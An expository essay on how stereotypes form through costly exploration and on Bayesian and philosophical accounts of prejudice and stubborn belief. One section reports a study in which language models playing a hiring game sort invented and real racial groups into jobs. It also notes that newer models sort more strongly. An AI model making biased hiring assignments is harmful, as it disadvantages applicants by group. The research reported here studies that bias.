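A Thompson sampler makes large errors in 40 rounds, but they are not permanent. A beta distribution gives every range of success rates some probability, so every group always has some chance of producing the highest draw. Suppose the learner is nearly certain that its favourite group succeeds 90% of the time. A draw for an untried group exceeds 0.9 in 10% of rounds. For a group whose only member tried so far was a bad helper, that happens in 1% of rounds, and each further bad helper divides the chance by ten. An unlucky group will often get no second trial in a game of 40 rounds, but it will almost certainly get one in a game of 1,000. If the game never ends, the learner tries every group infinitely many times, and its estimates converge to the true rates.

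The short-sighted employer who stopped hiring from group B after one bad hire had an equally open prior but never corrected her estimate. The two differ only in how they choose whom to sample next.

Thompson sampling can still be very slow to learn how much worse a group is, even though it finds out much earlier that the group is worse. The number of visits to a worse group grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the best group succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, theory predicts roughly 14 visits to the worse group in 1,000 rounds and 27 in a million.

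It is unclear from 40 rounds whether people behave like the Thompson sampler or the short-sighted employer in the long run. In the supplement to the 2021 accepted manuscript, Bai and colleagues note that some participants appeared to pick at random, while others came closer to the best strategy for a game of fixed length. That strategy explores less as the end approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which to use new information. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that Thompson sampling is optimal for games without an end.

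Because the groups were equal, a player also lost nothing by neglecting three of them. Somebody who picked only Tufas in Toma City could expect 36 points, the same as somebody who treated all four groups alike, so the players had no financial reason to find out that they were wrong. The employer who avoided an equally good group, by contrast, had to pay higher wages if others avoided it too.

### Jobs that require warmth or competence

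Real stereotypes involve more than a single scale from good to bad. People may see one group as friendly but incompetent and another as capable but cold. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), tried to produce such stereotypes by turning the game into a hiring task. In each of 40 rounds, the mayor of Toma City asks the player to recommend someone for one of 20 kinds of job. The jobs fall into four types. Doctors are seen as warm and competent, lawyers as competent but cold, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors as neither. Every group again succeeds 90% of the time in every job.

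Players generalised from one job to similar ones. If a Reku did well as a custodian, they might also recommend Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers. Four groups and four types of job make 16 possible combinations. Among 403 participants, those who made their own recommendations concentrated them about as much as if they had spread them equally over only nine combinations. For participants who watched the mayor choose at random, the equivalent figure was 14. Those who made their own recommendations also rated the groups as further apart in warmth and competence, but this effect was smaller.

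After the game, when participants could no longer correct their impressions, they imagined 100 new applicants from each group and said how many they would recommend for each job. Their recommendations were still uneven.

A further experiment with 807 people tested three ways to make players explore more. According to the supplement to *Costly Exploration*, they worked as follows:

- A diversity bonus paid an extra 1/(N + 1) points for each recommendation, where N was the number of times the player had already recommended that group for that type of job. A new combination earned a full extra point, and the tenth use of the same one earned 0.1.
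- A lower success rate of 10% for every group made it harder to find a group that seemed good enough.
- Travel restrictions made two of the four groups unavailable in 90% of rounds.

Players without any of these changes used the equivalent of about eight of the 16 combinations, and the three changes raised this to between 12 and 13. The changes had less effect on what players believed. The lower success rate reduced the differences between players' ratings of the groups by about a third, while the bonus and the travel restrictions each reduced them by about a sixth. With controls for age, sex and other characteristics, these last two reductions narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

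### The same game with language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the hiring game. The model received the mayor's instructions, chose a group for each vacancy, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. It played all 40 rounds in one conversation, and the results of those rounds were its only evidence about the groups. The team revised the paper in July 2026, when it was an oral presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

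The researchers measured how far each group ended up in one type of job. Their stratification index is

2 − average entropy of a group's distribution over the four types of job

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the group's hires in each type. It is 2 if the hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they are all in one, so the index runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). A group with seven hires in one type, two in another and one in a third scores 0.84, and a group with 85% of its hires in one type and 15% in another scores 1.39.

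In the 2025 version of the paper, human players averaged 0.84 and the main models averaged 1.39. Random assignment scored 0.25, because chance alone makes ten or so hires uneven. The main models were GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba and DeepSeek-R1. Their developers have all since released newer models. The highest score was 1.83, for o3, and the lowest was 0.89, for Qwen when prompted to reason before answering.

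Models might have associated the invented names with certain jobs before the game began. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models a single vacancy at a time with no earlier results, and found almost no sorting. The jobs each group got also varied between runs about as much as between human players. The sorting therefore came mostly from chance results early in each game.

The researchers also replaced the invented groups with white, black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted these groups about as strongly as before, but now in much the same way every time. The models seem to have started with existing stereotypes, much as a player with a strong prior would.

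Within each family of models, newer and larger versions sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first, more than eight times the score of the older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored no higher than random assignment. Newer models did better on BBQ, a standard test for familiar stereotypes in single answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results and so return more readily to whatever has worked. As with human players, this did not make them less successful in the basic game, because every assignment succeeds equally often.

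To test whether models could detect real differences, the researchers gave each group a success rate of 90% in one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others, with a different best type for each group. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a type of job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did no better when they were told they had 80 rounds and played them all. But the differences are too small to detect reliably in so few rounds. Even a player who tried every group equally often in every type of job, and then named the one with the best record, would be right only about a third of the time after 40 rounds and 39% after 80.

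### Asking for diversity in the goal

Wu and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the sorting. Asking models to reason first usually lowered the index slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered it significantly in only one of the four models tested. Reducing all success rates to 10% reduced sorting much more in some models than in others. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each candidate's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo.

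Prompts about fairness had mixed results, but adding the diversity bonus from the human experiment to the goal worked for almost every model, though not for Gemini. Most of the other models scored lower than both random assignment and people who played with the same bonus.

The models may not have learned that the groups were equal, because the bonus rewards variety directly and a model can earn it by rotating through the groups without drawing any conclusions about them. In a test where the groups did differ, each being suited to one type of job, the bonus lowered the success rate of the hires because it rewarded models for giving jobs to less suitable candidates. The subsidy that Komiyama and Noda proposed avoids part of this problem, since it shrinks as evidence comes in. The diversity bonus also shrinks with use, but it takes no account of whether the earlier hires succeeded.

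## The prejudiced believer and the counterexample

The players in Toma City judged each group by the results they saw. Outside the game, people often hear what a group is like from parents, teachers and neighbours long before they meet enough of its members to judge. In *The Epistemology of Prejudice* (2013), Begby asks whether someone who keeps such a belief after meeting people who do not fit it must be doing something wrong.

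The example comes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, and Miranda Fricker also discusses it. Solomon grows up in a small, isolated farming community in a poor country and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. No woman he knows has shown any talent for it, and everyone around him says the same. Arpaly and Fricker agree that he is not at fault so far. He then wins a place at a university, where he regularly meets women who are very good at abstract thinking. If he keeps his belief, they say, he is prejudiced, because he has failed to respond to the evidence.

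Begby replies that this treats Solomon's belief as a universal generalisation, like "all ravens are black", which a single white raven refutes. But Solomon knows that men differ in intelligence too. Begby gives him a cousin, Ron, whom Solomon considers as dim as most women. Solomon's belief is more plausibly about the difference between two group means, with overlapping bell curves and the women's centred lower. One brilliant woman doesn't refute that belief, just as one tall woman doesn't refute the claim that men are taller on average.

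### A university is a skewed sample

Solomon can also point out that universities select for intelligence. He always thought that some women were very clever, and he would expect to find them at a university. Begby concludes that if Solomon was entitled to his belief before he arrived, he has no clear reason to give it up now.

Suppose, for illustration, that ability has a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, that men average 100, that Solomon believes women average 90, and that the university admits everyone above 115. If he is right, the male students average 122.9 and the female students 121.2. If women also average 100, both groups of students average 122.9. Solomon would need a large sample and precise measurements to detect a gap of 1.7 points, so the ability of the women he meets is very weak evidence about whether he is right.

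He can learn much more from the number of women. If he is right, 16% of men and 5% of women are above the bar, so with equal numbers of applicants, 23% of the students will be women. If the groups are equal, half will be. If 21 of the first 42 students he meets are women, the data favour equality over his belief by about 1,300 to one. He could still keep his belief if he thought the university had a lower bar for women. Conversely, where poverty or custom keeps able women from applying, only 23% of students may be women even though the groups are equal, and the count will seem to confirm what he learned at home. He can infer the difference in ability from the count only if he knows how people come to apply and be admitted.

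### How long the belief can last

Solomon's original opinion of women might have been so low that the two curves hardly overlapped. Begby accepts that Solomon would then have to revise it because of the women at the university. But Solomon could conclude that the gap was smaller than he had thought and still believe in a gap. In the chapter *The Epistemology of Prejudice Maintenance* of his 2021 book *Prejudice: A Study in Non-Ideal Epistemology*, Begby similarly argues that the right response to contrary evidence may be only to lower one's probability for the belief, which leaves the believer less prejudiced but still prejudiced.

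That is true of any single revision. But if Solomon's prior leaves the truth open, each further random sample tends to move him closer to it. According to *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence* (Napolitano 2023), Begby concedes in his book that enough meetings with intelligent women in shops, in cafés and on public transport would make the belief irrational. However, he thinks such evidence is weak and rare, because most overheard conversation is small talk, Solomon may reasonably trust his friends more, and a prejudiced society tends to prevent the encounters that would correct him.

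The quality of the evidence greatly affects how much of it Solomon needs. Suppose his prior for the gap has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the true gap is 0. If he could measure ability exactly, he would need about 112 randomly chosen people from each group to halve his estimate. If he instead judged ability from overheard remarks, with an error whose standard deviation is 40, he would need about 910 from each group.

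Solomon would need far fewer observations if his prior were weaker, and his upbringing probably doesn't justify a strong one. In *Prejudiced Belief* (Cardiff University, 2021), Begby describes people who grow up where others present prejudice as plain truth, and asks what else they should believe. They could believe the same thing less firmly, because testimony can justify a best guess without justifying much confidence in it. Two hundred villagers who learned an opinion from one another provide weaker evidence than 200 independent witnesses, and none of them has seen what women in the village would do with the schooling that men get.

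Critics could also blame Solomon for not looking further once he had met women who surprised him. Begby answers that everyone neglects evidence in this way. Fricker herself treats the stereotype of the dishonest used-car salesman as reliable, and few people who share it have ever checked. This is a fair reply to anyone who singles Solomon out, although he has more opportunity to check his belief than most of them do, because he shares a classroom with women every day.

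### Warnings about what outsiders will say

In the book, Begby adds a mechanism he calls evidential preemption. McKenna, reviewing the book in *Prejudice*, explains this as testimony that comes with an instruction to discount later testimony against it. For example, Solomon's father might tell him that women cannot reason and that people in the city will deny it. Begby argues that if Solomon is justified in accepting the first claim, he is usually justified in accepting the second.

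Suppose that before the warning, Solomon thought there was a 10% chance that city people would contradict his father if his father was right, and a 90% chance if he was wrong. Hearing a contradiction would then have multiplied the odds against his father by nine. If the warning raises that 10% to 80%, the same contradiction multiplies them by only about 1.1. The belief now survives because the likelihood has changed, and the prior can be as open as before. But Solomon should also ask how probable the warning was. A father who was wrong and had already heard the objections would have at least as much reason to give it.

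Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, complains that Begby ignores 60 years of psychological research on how people resist an argument better after meeting a weakened form of it. William McGuire showed this experimentally in 1961, and researchers now use the technique against misinformation, for example in a 15-minute online game. Madva also objects more broadly that Begby relies on invented characters who are cut off from the truth. Hardly anyone denies that such a person could be rational, Madva argues, and Begby does not show how common such people are. McKenna similarly notes that Begby sets out conditions under which prejudiced beliefs would be justified, but does not argue that many actual ones are. Begby's case therefore shows that people can hold on to a false belief about a group without reasoning badly, but leaves open how often they do so.

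### Claims about how many and claims about why

Begby compares stereotypes to generic statements such as "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although only female ducks lay them. Napolitano points out that there is more than one kind of generic. "American barns are red" is true because most of them are. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is true although most die young, since those that live long do so because they are sea turtles.

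A stereotype of the second kind can withstand any count of cases. Someone who believes that women are homemakers by nature can accept that most women have careers. The belief makes no sample of women's careers more or less probable than its denial does, so the likelihood ratio is always one. This is an identification problem, and it would remain even if the believer's prior were completely open.

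Other evidence can still count against the explanation. Napolitano thinks that most prejudices are partly claims about what people are like by nature, and that Solomon would meet evidence against such a claim at the university. He would learn how long women were excluded from education, hear people contradict him, and meet able women without finding anything that made them exceptions. She thinks this evidence should at least lower his confidence. She contrasts him with Harry Potter, another of Begby's examples, who believes on his friend Ron's word that members of Slytherin, a house at his school, are slimy. Harry keeps the belief after meeting exceptions, and nobody calls him prejudiced. Begby suggests that people judge the two differently because Harry's belief is true. Napolitano answers that Harry, unlike Solomon, meets no good rival explanation for what he sees.

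She admits that this does not refute Begby. Someone at an isolated university might never meet the women or learn the history. A defender of the usual view could then say it is too early to tell whether he is prejudiced.

Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, objects to Begby's definition of a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype that targets a group. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, one person believes on solid evidence that men are more violent than women, and another rejects the evidence because he does not want it to be true. Begby's definition counts only the first as prejudiced, when it seems that only the second is. Vinten agrees that a rational person can hold a negative stereotype, so his objection concerns the word "prejudice" more than the reasoning.

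### Kripke's paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke devised a puzzle in which a person who knows something seems entitled to ignore all evidence against it. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Kelly states the puzzle in terms of justified belief, using the claim that the death penalty deters murder. If the claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. So a person who is justified in believing the claim seems justified in ignoring every study that contradicts it.

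Gilbert Harman gave the standard answer in 1973. The person is justified in expecting contrary evidence to be misleading only while she is justified in believing the claim. When the evidence arrives, she may lose that justification, and with it her reason for dismissing the evidence.

Probabilities make the step clear. Suppose she is 95% sure of the claim, and a certain finding has a 5% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The probability that the finding turns up and the claim is false is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Beforehand, therefore, she can be 97.5% sure that the finding will either not turn up or be misleading. But once it does turn up, the probability that it is misleading is

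0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.025) = 66%

Roy Sorensen, who developed Harman's answer, called this "junk knowledge". The believer can know that the finding will be misleading if it appears, but she cannot use that knowledge, because she loses it when the finding appears.

If she had started out 100% certain of her belief, she would have been sure, both before and after seeing the finding, that it was misleading. So from her own point of view, Kripke's reasoning works if her prior is dogmatic.

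Kelly adds that reasoning in Kripke's way makes a person's beliefs depend on the order in which she gets her evidence. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree, and she consults both. She believes whichever expert she sees first and dismisses the other, even if she chose the first because his office was closer. Bayesian updating gives the same result in any order.

Kelly allows some exceptions. Zeno's contemporaries could reject his proofs that motion is impossible even if they couldn't find the mistake. They had much better reason to believe that things move than to believe that they could spot every flaw in a clever argument.

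### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Real people do not usually ignore unwelcome evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Both sides reported becoming more convinced of what they already believed. They read the findings against their view more carefully than those for it, and many of the faults they found were real.

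Kelly argues that this kind of scrutiny can be reasonable. In one of his examples, Socrates offers Cebes a proof that the soul is immortal. Cebes disbelieves the conclusion, so he examines the proof more closely than usual and finds an equivocation. His disbelief explains why he looked, but he rejects the proof because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who had hoped the proof was sound. People also search harder for other explanations of facts that do not fit their beliefs. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, an opponent of the death penalty is more likely than a supporter to think of other differences between the states that could explain the gap. Scientists also spend more effort on anomalies than on results their theory already explains, and Kelly doubts that this makes them unreasonable.

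Yet many reasonable steps of this kind can add up to an unreasonable result. Suppose there are ten studies on each side, half of the studies on each side have a fatal flaw, and each sound study shifts the odds by a factor of two. A believer checks only the studies against her view and correctly discards five. If she takes all ten supporting studies at face value, she counts ten studies for her view and five against it, so the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 32, although the evidence was evenly balanced.

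Kelly's remedy is for anyone who knows about this tendency to be less confident in beliefs that have benefited from it. In the example, the believer should remember that about half of the friendly studies she did not check are probably worthless too. Each unchecked study then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.4, and ten of them by about 29. The five sound hostile studies shift the odds by 32 in the other direction, so she ends up almost exactly where she began. Kelly thinks that someone who has never heard of the tendency can still be reasonable in her belief, as she would be if a friend had told her only the bad news about an acquaintance without her knowing that the good news was left out.

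Lord and colleagues took a more permissive view, that people with good grounds for a belief may give more credence to studies that agree with it. Kelly objects that the order in which people met the studies would then decide what they believe. A Bayesian can avoid that result and still give less credence to the study that contradicts her belief. Suppose she is 90% sure of a claim and reads two studies, one supporting it and one contradicting it. Before she sees the results, each study is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. Afterwards, she should think it 60% likely that the supporting study is good and only 21% likely that the contradicting one is. But she should still be 90% sure of the claim, not more, because the two results cancel out.

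Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that standard Bayesian theory forbids the hardening, since the average of a person's possible posteriors must equal her prior. He thinks this is too strict when evidence is ambiguous. His example is a search for a word that completes a string of letters. Suppose that half of such strings have a solution, and that a person finds half of the solutions that exist. A quarter of the time she finds a word and becomes certain that the string has a solution. Otherwise, a standard Bayesian who knows these rates lowers her confidence to one third, which keeps her average at 50%. Dorst argues that someone who has found nothing may be unsure what her failure means and may reasonably stay near 50%. If she drops only to 45%, her average rises to 59%. In the same way, he argues, it can be rational to drift towards one's own side if one's beliefs make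 it easier to spot flaws in the other side's arguments. The defence is weaker for someone who knows how often she misses solutions, since she can calculate that her confidence should fall to one third.

### Trapped priors

In a 2021 essay, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the name "trapped prior" to a belief so strong that it changes how the evidence feels. In his example, a person with a phobia of dogs meets a friendly dog, finds the meeting frightening because she expected it to be, and counts it as another frightening meeting. Someone with a strong prejudice might similarly come away from an ordinary conversation thinking the other person was rude or stupid.

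The ordinary employer's case shows how such a trap can work. Her prior for the difference between the groups had a mean of −10 and carried as much weight as data on 18 people from each group, and the true difference was 0. If she compares one member of each group and the two do not differ, correct updating takes her to −10 × 18/19, or −9.47. But suppose she perceives that estimate as the gap between the two people and treats it as a fresh measurement. Her belief then moves only to −9.97. As she grows more confident, her impressions come still closer to what she expects. After 100 such comparisons she is at −9.55, whereas a correct updater would be at −1.5. If she continued forever, she would approach −9.47, the estimate she should have reached after the first comparison.

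She is trapped because she uses the prior twice, first to form her impression and then to weigh it. A correct Bayesian counts the prior and each observation only once, and would keep updating even from the stubborn prior, though slowly. Describing a trapped prior as merely very strong therefore overlooks the double counting. More of the same encounters would not help her, but written scores that she could not misperceive might.

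### What people do with accurate information

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues that people do not update by anything like Bayes' rule. His evidence is that people fail to learn what they should, keep beliefs they should revise, and sometimes hold a belief more strongly after seeing evidence against it. He knows that single errors prove little, since adults in one experiment ignored base rates that four-year-olds in another used correctly. He therefore looks for errors that the mind produces when it is working normally.

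His example of the second kind comes from Craig Anderson and colleagues. Most people have no view on whether good firefighters like risk or avoid it, and can easily think of reasons for either. Anderson and colleagues gave participants case histories that supported one view, and later told them that the cases were invented. Many still believed in the connection. They had no strong prior to begin with, so stubbornness cannot explain the result. They may have thought up their own reasons while reading the cases, and kept them after the cases were discredited.

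Giving employers accurate figures about groups tests their beliefs more directly. An employer who underpays members of group B may dislike them or may be wrong about their average output. Bohren and colleagues discuss three ways to tell which: varying how much information employers have about individuals, asking employers what they believe, and telling them the groups' true averages. If employers stop underpaying B once they have the correct figures, they were probably wrong about B's average output.

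The influence of implicit bias in the online experiment on black and white workers suggests that some employers had a motive for not learning. But employers in Lepage's puzzle market often overreacted to results, whereas a stubborn or dogmatic employer would react too little.

### Why behaviour rarely reveals the cause

Suppose an employer believes that the gap is −10. She sees scores for 1,000 people from each group that show no gap, and revises her estimate to −6.4. The stubborn employer, whose prior carries as much weight as data on 1,800 people per group, should report this figure. But an employer with the ordinary prior would report the same figure if she moved only 36% as far as Bayes' rule requires, or if she thought it 64% likely that the researchers would report equality whatever the truth was. The table shows what happens when more batches of 1,000 also show no gap.

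| Reason for the slow change | After 1,000 per group | After 2,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn prior, correct updating | −6.4 | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| Ordinary prior, 36% of the required change each time | −6.4 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| Ordinary prior, distrust of the researchers | −6.4 | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Dogmatic prior that allows only −20 to −5 | −5.1 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

After one batch, the dogmatic employer in the last row has the smallest error. She started at −12.5, so she also looks the most willing to learn. The distrustful employer looks the most dogmatic, although her prior excludes nothing and figures from a source she trusted would quickly correct her. Most experiments that provide information do so only once, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

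Wages and hiring decisions reveal even less than reported estimates. An employer might accept the figures and believe the gap is only 0.2 points, but dislike members of B enough to want a further discount of 6.2. Her offers would match those the first three employers make after the first batch.

Researchers can learn more by showing some people figures that favour a group and others figures that count against it. If a person would become more confident in her belief whichever figures she saw, no prior can explain it and her updating must be at fault. Distinguishing a stubborn prior from a dogmatic one is harder. If an employer still puts the gap at −9.9 after seeing 10,000 people from each group, she may be certain of a value near −9.9, or she may have started at −10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Researchers could ask her in advance which results would change her mind, although she may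 not know.

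## Whether reason forbids giving a possibility zero probability

The employers with dogmatic priors applied Bayes' rule correctly, so any mistake they made was in giving some values zero probability before they saw any scores. The statistician Dennis Lindley had a rule against this, which reserves the probabilities 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley thought that even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese should get a little probability, perhaps one in a million, since otherwise an army of astronauts could bring back samples of cheese without changing your mind.

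A prior probability of one in a million that the moon is made of cheese is enough for evidence to change the belief. Suppose each sample is a thousand times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it is not. Two independent samples then bring the odds to about even, and a third makes them about a thousand to one in favour.

### The demand for regularity

Philosophers use "regularity" for the general requirement that anything possible have a probability greater than zero (Hájek, *Staying Regular*). They differ over what counts as possible. Abner Shimony meant logical possibility, so that only contradictions get probability zero, while David Lewis seems to have meant whatever could have been the case.

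The best-known argument for regularity, which the astronauts illustrate, is that updating cannot raise a probability of zero, so anyone who wants to be able to learn that something is true must start by giving it a probability above zero.

Shimony and John Kemeny added an argument about betting in 1955. Bayesians often defend the axioms of probability on the grounds that a person who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Shimony and Kemeny noticed that someone can obey the axioms and still approve of a bet that she may lose and cannot win. The employer, for example, is sure that group B trails group A by 5 to 20 points. A colleague proposes a bet in which she pays him $1,000 if the gap is smaller than 5 points and he pays her nothing otherwise. She gives a gap that small zero probability, so by her own probabilities the bet is fair.

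But a fair bet gives her no reason either to accept or to refuse it. She could protect herself by declining any bet that offers no gain, without changing any of her probabilities. The argument shows that her probabilities leave out something she may care about, but not that they are irrational.

### Why exact values must get zero

On a continuous scale, nobody can satisfy regularity with ordinary numbers. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every possibility with a positive probability appears somewhere in this series, so one could number them all first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a line are too numerous to be numbered this way. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, states that with more than countably many exclusive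 alternatives, at least one gets probability zero. The counting argument above shows that nearly all of them do.

Some defenders of regularity turn to the hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than any fraction. Each point could then get an infinitely small probability instead of zero. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this does not help. Imagine tossing a fair coin once a second for ever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability one half, and so must all the tosses after it. But the later tosses are themselves an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then

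x = ½ × x

and the only solution is zero. An infinitely small number will not do, because half of it is a different number.

A defender can deny that the two endless runs are equally probable, since the one that starts with the second toss requires one head fewer. But then the probability of an endless run depends on which toss it starts with. The same problem arises on a circle. The points that lie 1, 2, 3 and so on radians from some starting point are all different, because π is irrational. If the circle turns by one radian, these points land on 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is the original set without its first point. Regularity gives that missing point a positive probability, so the turned set is less probable than the original. No regular probability can therefore treat a spinner as equally likely to stop in any direction.

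Using a richer number system does not guarantee that every possibility gets a probability above zero. Pruss proves, assuming the axiom of choice, that whatever numbers serve as probabilities, some possibility gets zero if there are more possibilities than available values. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, considers the ways to avoid zeros and finds problems with each. He proves that every assignment of probabilities gives uncountably many genuine possibilities a probability that is zero, infinitely small or vague, or gives them none.

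Easwaran (2014) thinks it is a mistake to look for richer numbers, such as the hyperreals, to distinguish very unlikely events from impossible ones. The event "the gap is exactly −7.3 points" contains a possible value and the impossible event contains none, even if both have probability zero. On this view, a person may give a possibility probability zero and still learn from it, provided that she has some way of updating on events of probability zero. The employer already does this when she observes an exact average on a continuous scale. That average had probability zero beforehand, and she updates on it by comparing the heights of density curves at that value.

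### Intervals instead of points

Learning a group mean requires much less than regularity, since the prior only has to give positive probability to every interval around the truth. The arguments against regularity don't apply to this requirement. Every such interval contains one with rational endpoints, and there are only countably many of those, so a prior can give each of them positive probability. The employer who rules out gaps smaller than five points therefore can't justify doing so by saying that some possibilities on a continuous scale must get zero probability.

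A prior that meets this demand may still give zero probability to many values. Suppose a third employer divides all her probability among the fractions, giving each of them some. If the true gap is −√2 points, then with enough data her belief will concentrate as closely as you like around −1.414, but she will remain certain that the gap is a fraction. Belot (2013) notes in *Bayesian Orgulity* that every prior on a continuous scale gives zero probability to some set of values that is large by the standards of topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits.

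This hardly matters to an employer, since no hiring decision depends on whether the gap is a fraction. When a single exact value does matter, as equality between groups may, she can give it a positive probability. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, recommends something similar for science in general. He argues that endless coin tosses and ideal spinners do not come up in practice, and that for the cases that do, one can choose an ordinary probability measure that keeps "enough" regularity.

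### A coherent dogmatist

Coherence, in the sense of obeying the probability axioms, does not even require giving every interval positive probability. To lose money whatever the gap is, the employer would have to lose at every gap from −20 to −5, the range she considers possible. Bets that she considers fair average out to zero over that range, so they cannot lose at every gap in it.

Shimony and Kemeny's argument is stronger here than it was for exact values, because she could easily have avoided approving the $1,000 bet by giving some probability to gaps above −5. She replies that such gaps are impossible, so the bet cannot lose. Whether she violates their demand depends on what counts as possible. She satisfies it trivially if she can decide that herself. But if everything logically possible counts, the demand covers far more than group means, including the possibility that every score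 she has ever seen was forged.

A subjective Bayesian, who holds that reason requires only coherence and leaves the rest of the prior to the individual, therefore cannot call her irrational. He can ask where her certainty came from, since no finite sample of scores could have produced it. He can also point out that she could hedge with almost no change to her forecasts by moving one millionth of her probability to the ordinary employer's prior, the bell curve centred on −10 with a standard deviation of 5. If 1,000 people from each group then showed a difference of 0, to the nearest point, the data would be about 180 billion times more probable under the bell curve than under her original prior. Her odds would then be 180,000 to one in favour of the bell curve, and she would estimate the gap at −0.2.

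But she believes this insurance covers something that cannot happen, so to her even a premium of one millionth is wasted. He can show her what she would gain if she were wrong, but she gives that possibility no weight. Bayesians who want to say more must add a requirement to coherence. When the unknowns are a few group means, requiring positive probability for every interval is a modest addition, because a coherent person can always meet it.

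### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot argues that Bayesians have a problem with certainty even if their priors are open. By the convergence theorems, a Bayesian's own prior gives probability one to her reaching the truth. Belot considers this a vice and calls it "orgulity", an old word for pride. She may know that many possible data streams would mislead her forever, yet she must give them a total probability of zero.

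His examples concern questions about endless sequences. Suppose an employer records each hire as good or bad and wonders whether the bad hires will one day stop permanently. She gives probability 1/2 to the view that hires are like tosses of a fair coin forever, and 1/2 to the view that they are like coin tosses up to some point and all good afterwards. If the second view is true, the probability that this point comes at the start is 1/2, after the first hire 1/4, after the second 1/8, and so on.

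If the kth hire is bad, the odds in favour of the bad hires ever stopping fall to 1 to 2ᵏ. If the next k + 1 hires are all good, the odds climb back to about 4 to 3. If the bad hires are numbers 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, each comes just after her odds have passed even.

| Bad hire | Her probability that bad hires will stop, just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 58% | 6% |
| 10th | 57% | 0.1% |
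| 22nd | 57% | 0.00002% |

Suppose an employer's bad hires never stop, and she never makes up her mind. Before she began hiring, she gave a combined probability of zero to this record and all others that would leave her undecided.

Belot proves that whenever no finite record can settle such a question in the believer's mind, the records that keep her wavering are "typical" in the topological sense. The idea can be pictured as a game in which two players take turns extending the record, each adding as many hires as he likes. Whatever the first player adds, the second can keep her wavering by adding a long run of good hires and then a bad one. Belot concludes that Bayesianism forbids "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

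### Replies to Belot

The most direct reply is that topological typicality is a poor guide to what to expect. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that a fair coin produces, with probability one, a sequence in which the share of heads settles at one half, yet such sequences are topologically atypical because the second player in the game can easily stop the share from settling. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), conclude that Belot's standard defeats itself, since a person who followed it would need extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. They suggest testing modesty instead by whether people who disagree let new facts settle their dispute. The employer with the coin-tossing prior has good reason to ignore the misleading records, since a fair coin produces a long enough run of good hires only once in 2,048 times after the 10th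 hire and about once in eight million after the 22nd.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, adds that we only ever see finite records. Every finite record is the beginning of some infinite sequence on which a Bayesian converges to the truth and of another on which she fails to, so she can't tell from observation which kind she is seeing. He therefore proposes a framework, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, that treats two events as the same if they differ only by something of probability zero. The sequences on which she fails have probability zero, so they drop out of this framework, and convergence has no exceptions.

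But the believer's own prior decides what has probability zero. Huttegger requires that the prior give some chance to every finite record, and the employer who is sure of a gap of 5 to 20 points meets that condition, because she thinks every finite set of scores is possible. She gives probability zero to the two averages coming together in the long run. Huttegger's framework treats that event as impossible, so the employer's beliefs also converge without exceptions.

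In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) drops the axiom of countable additivity, which says that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. A person who follows only the finite version of this rule can coherently give some probability to never reaching the truth. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, had rejected countable additivity on other grounds, and *Beyond Finite Additivity* leaves open whether to adopt it. But Gong et al. (2021) show that the "modest" beliefs that finite additivity allows can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, and this is worse than never settling on an answer.

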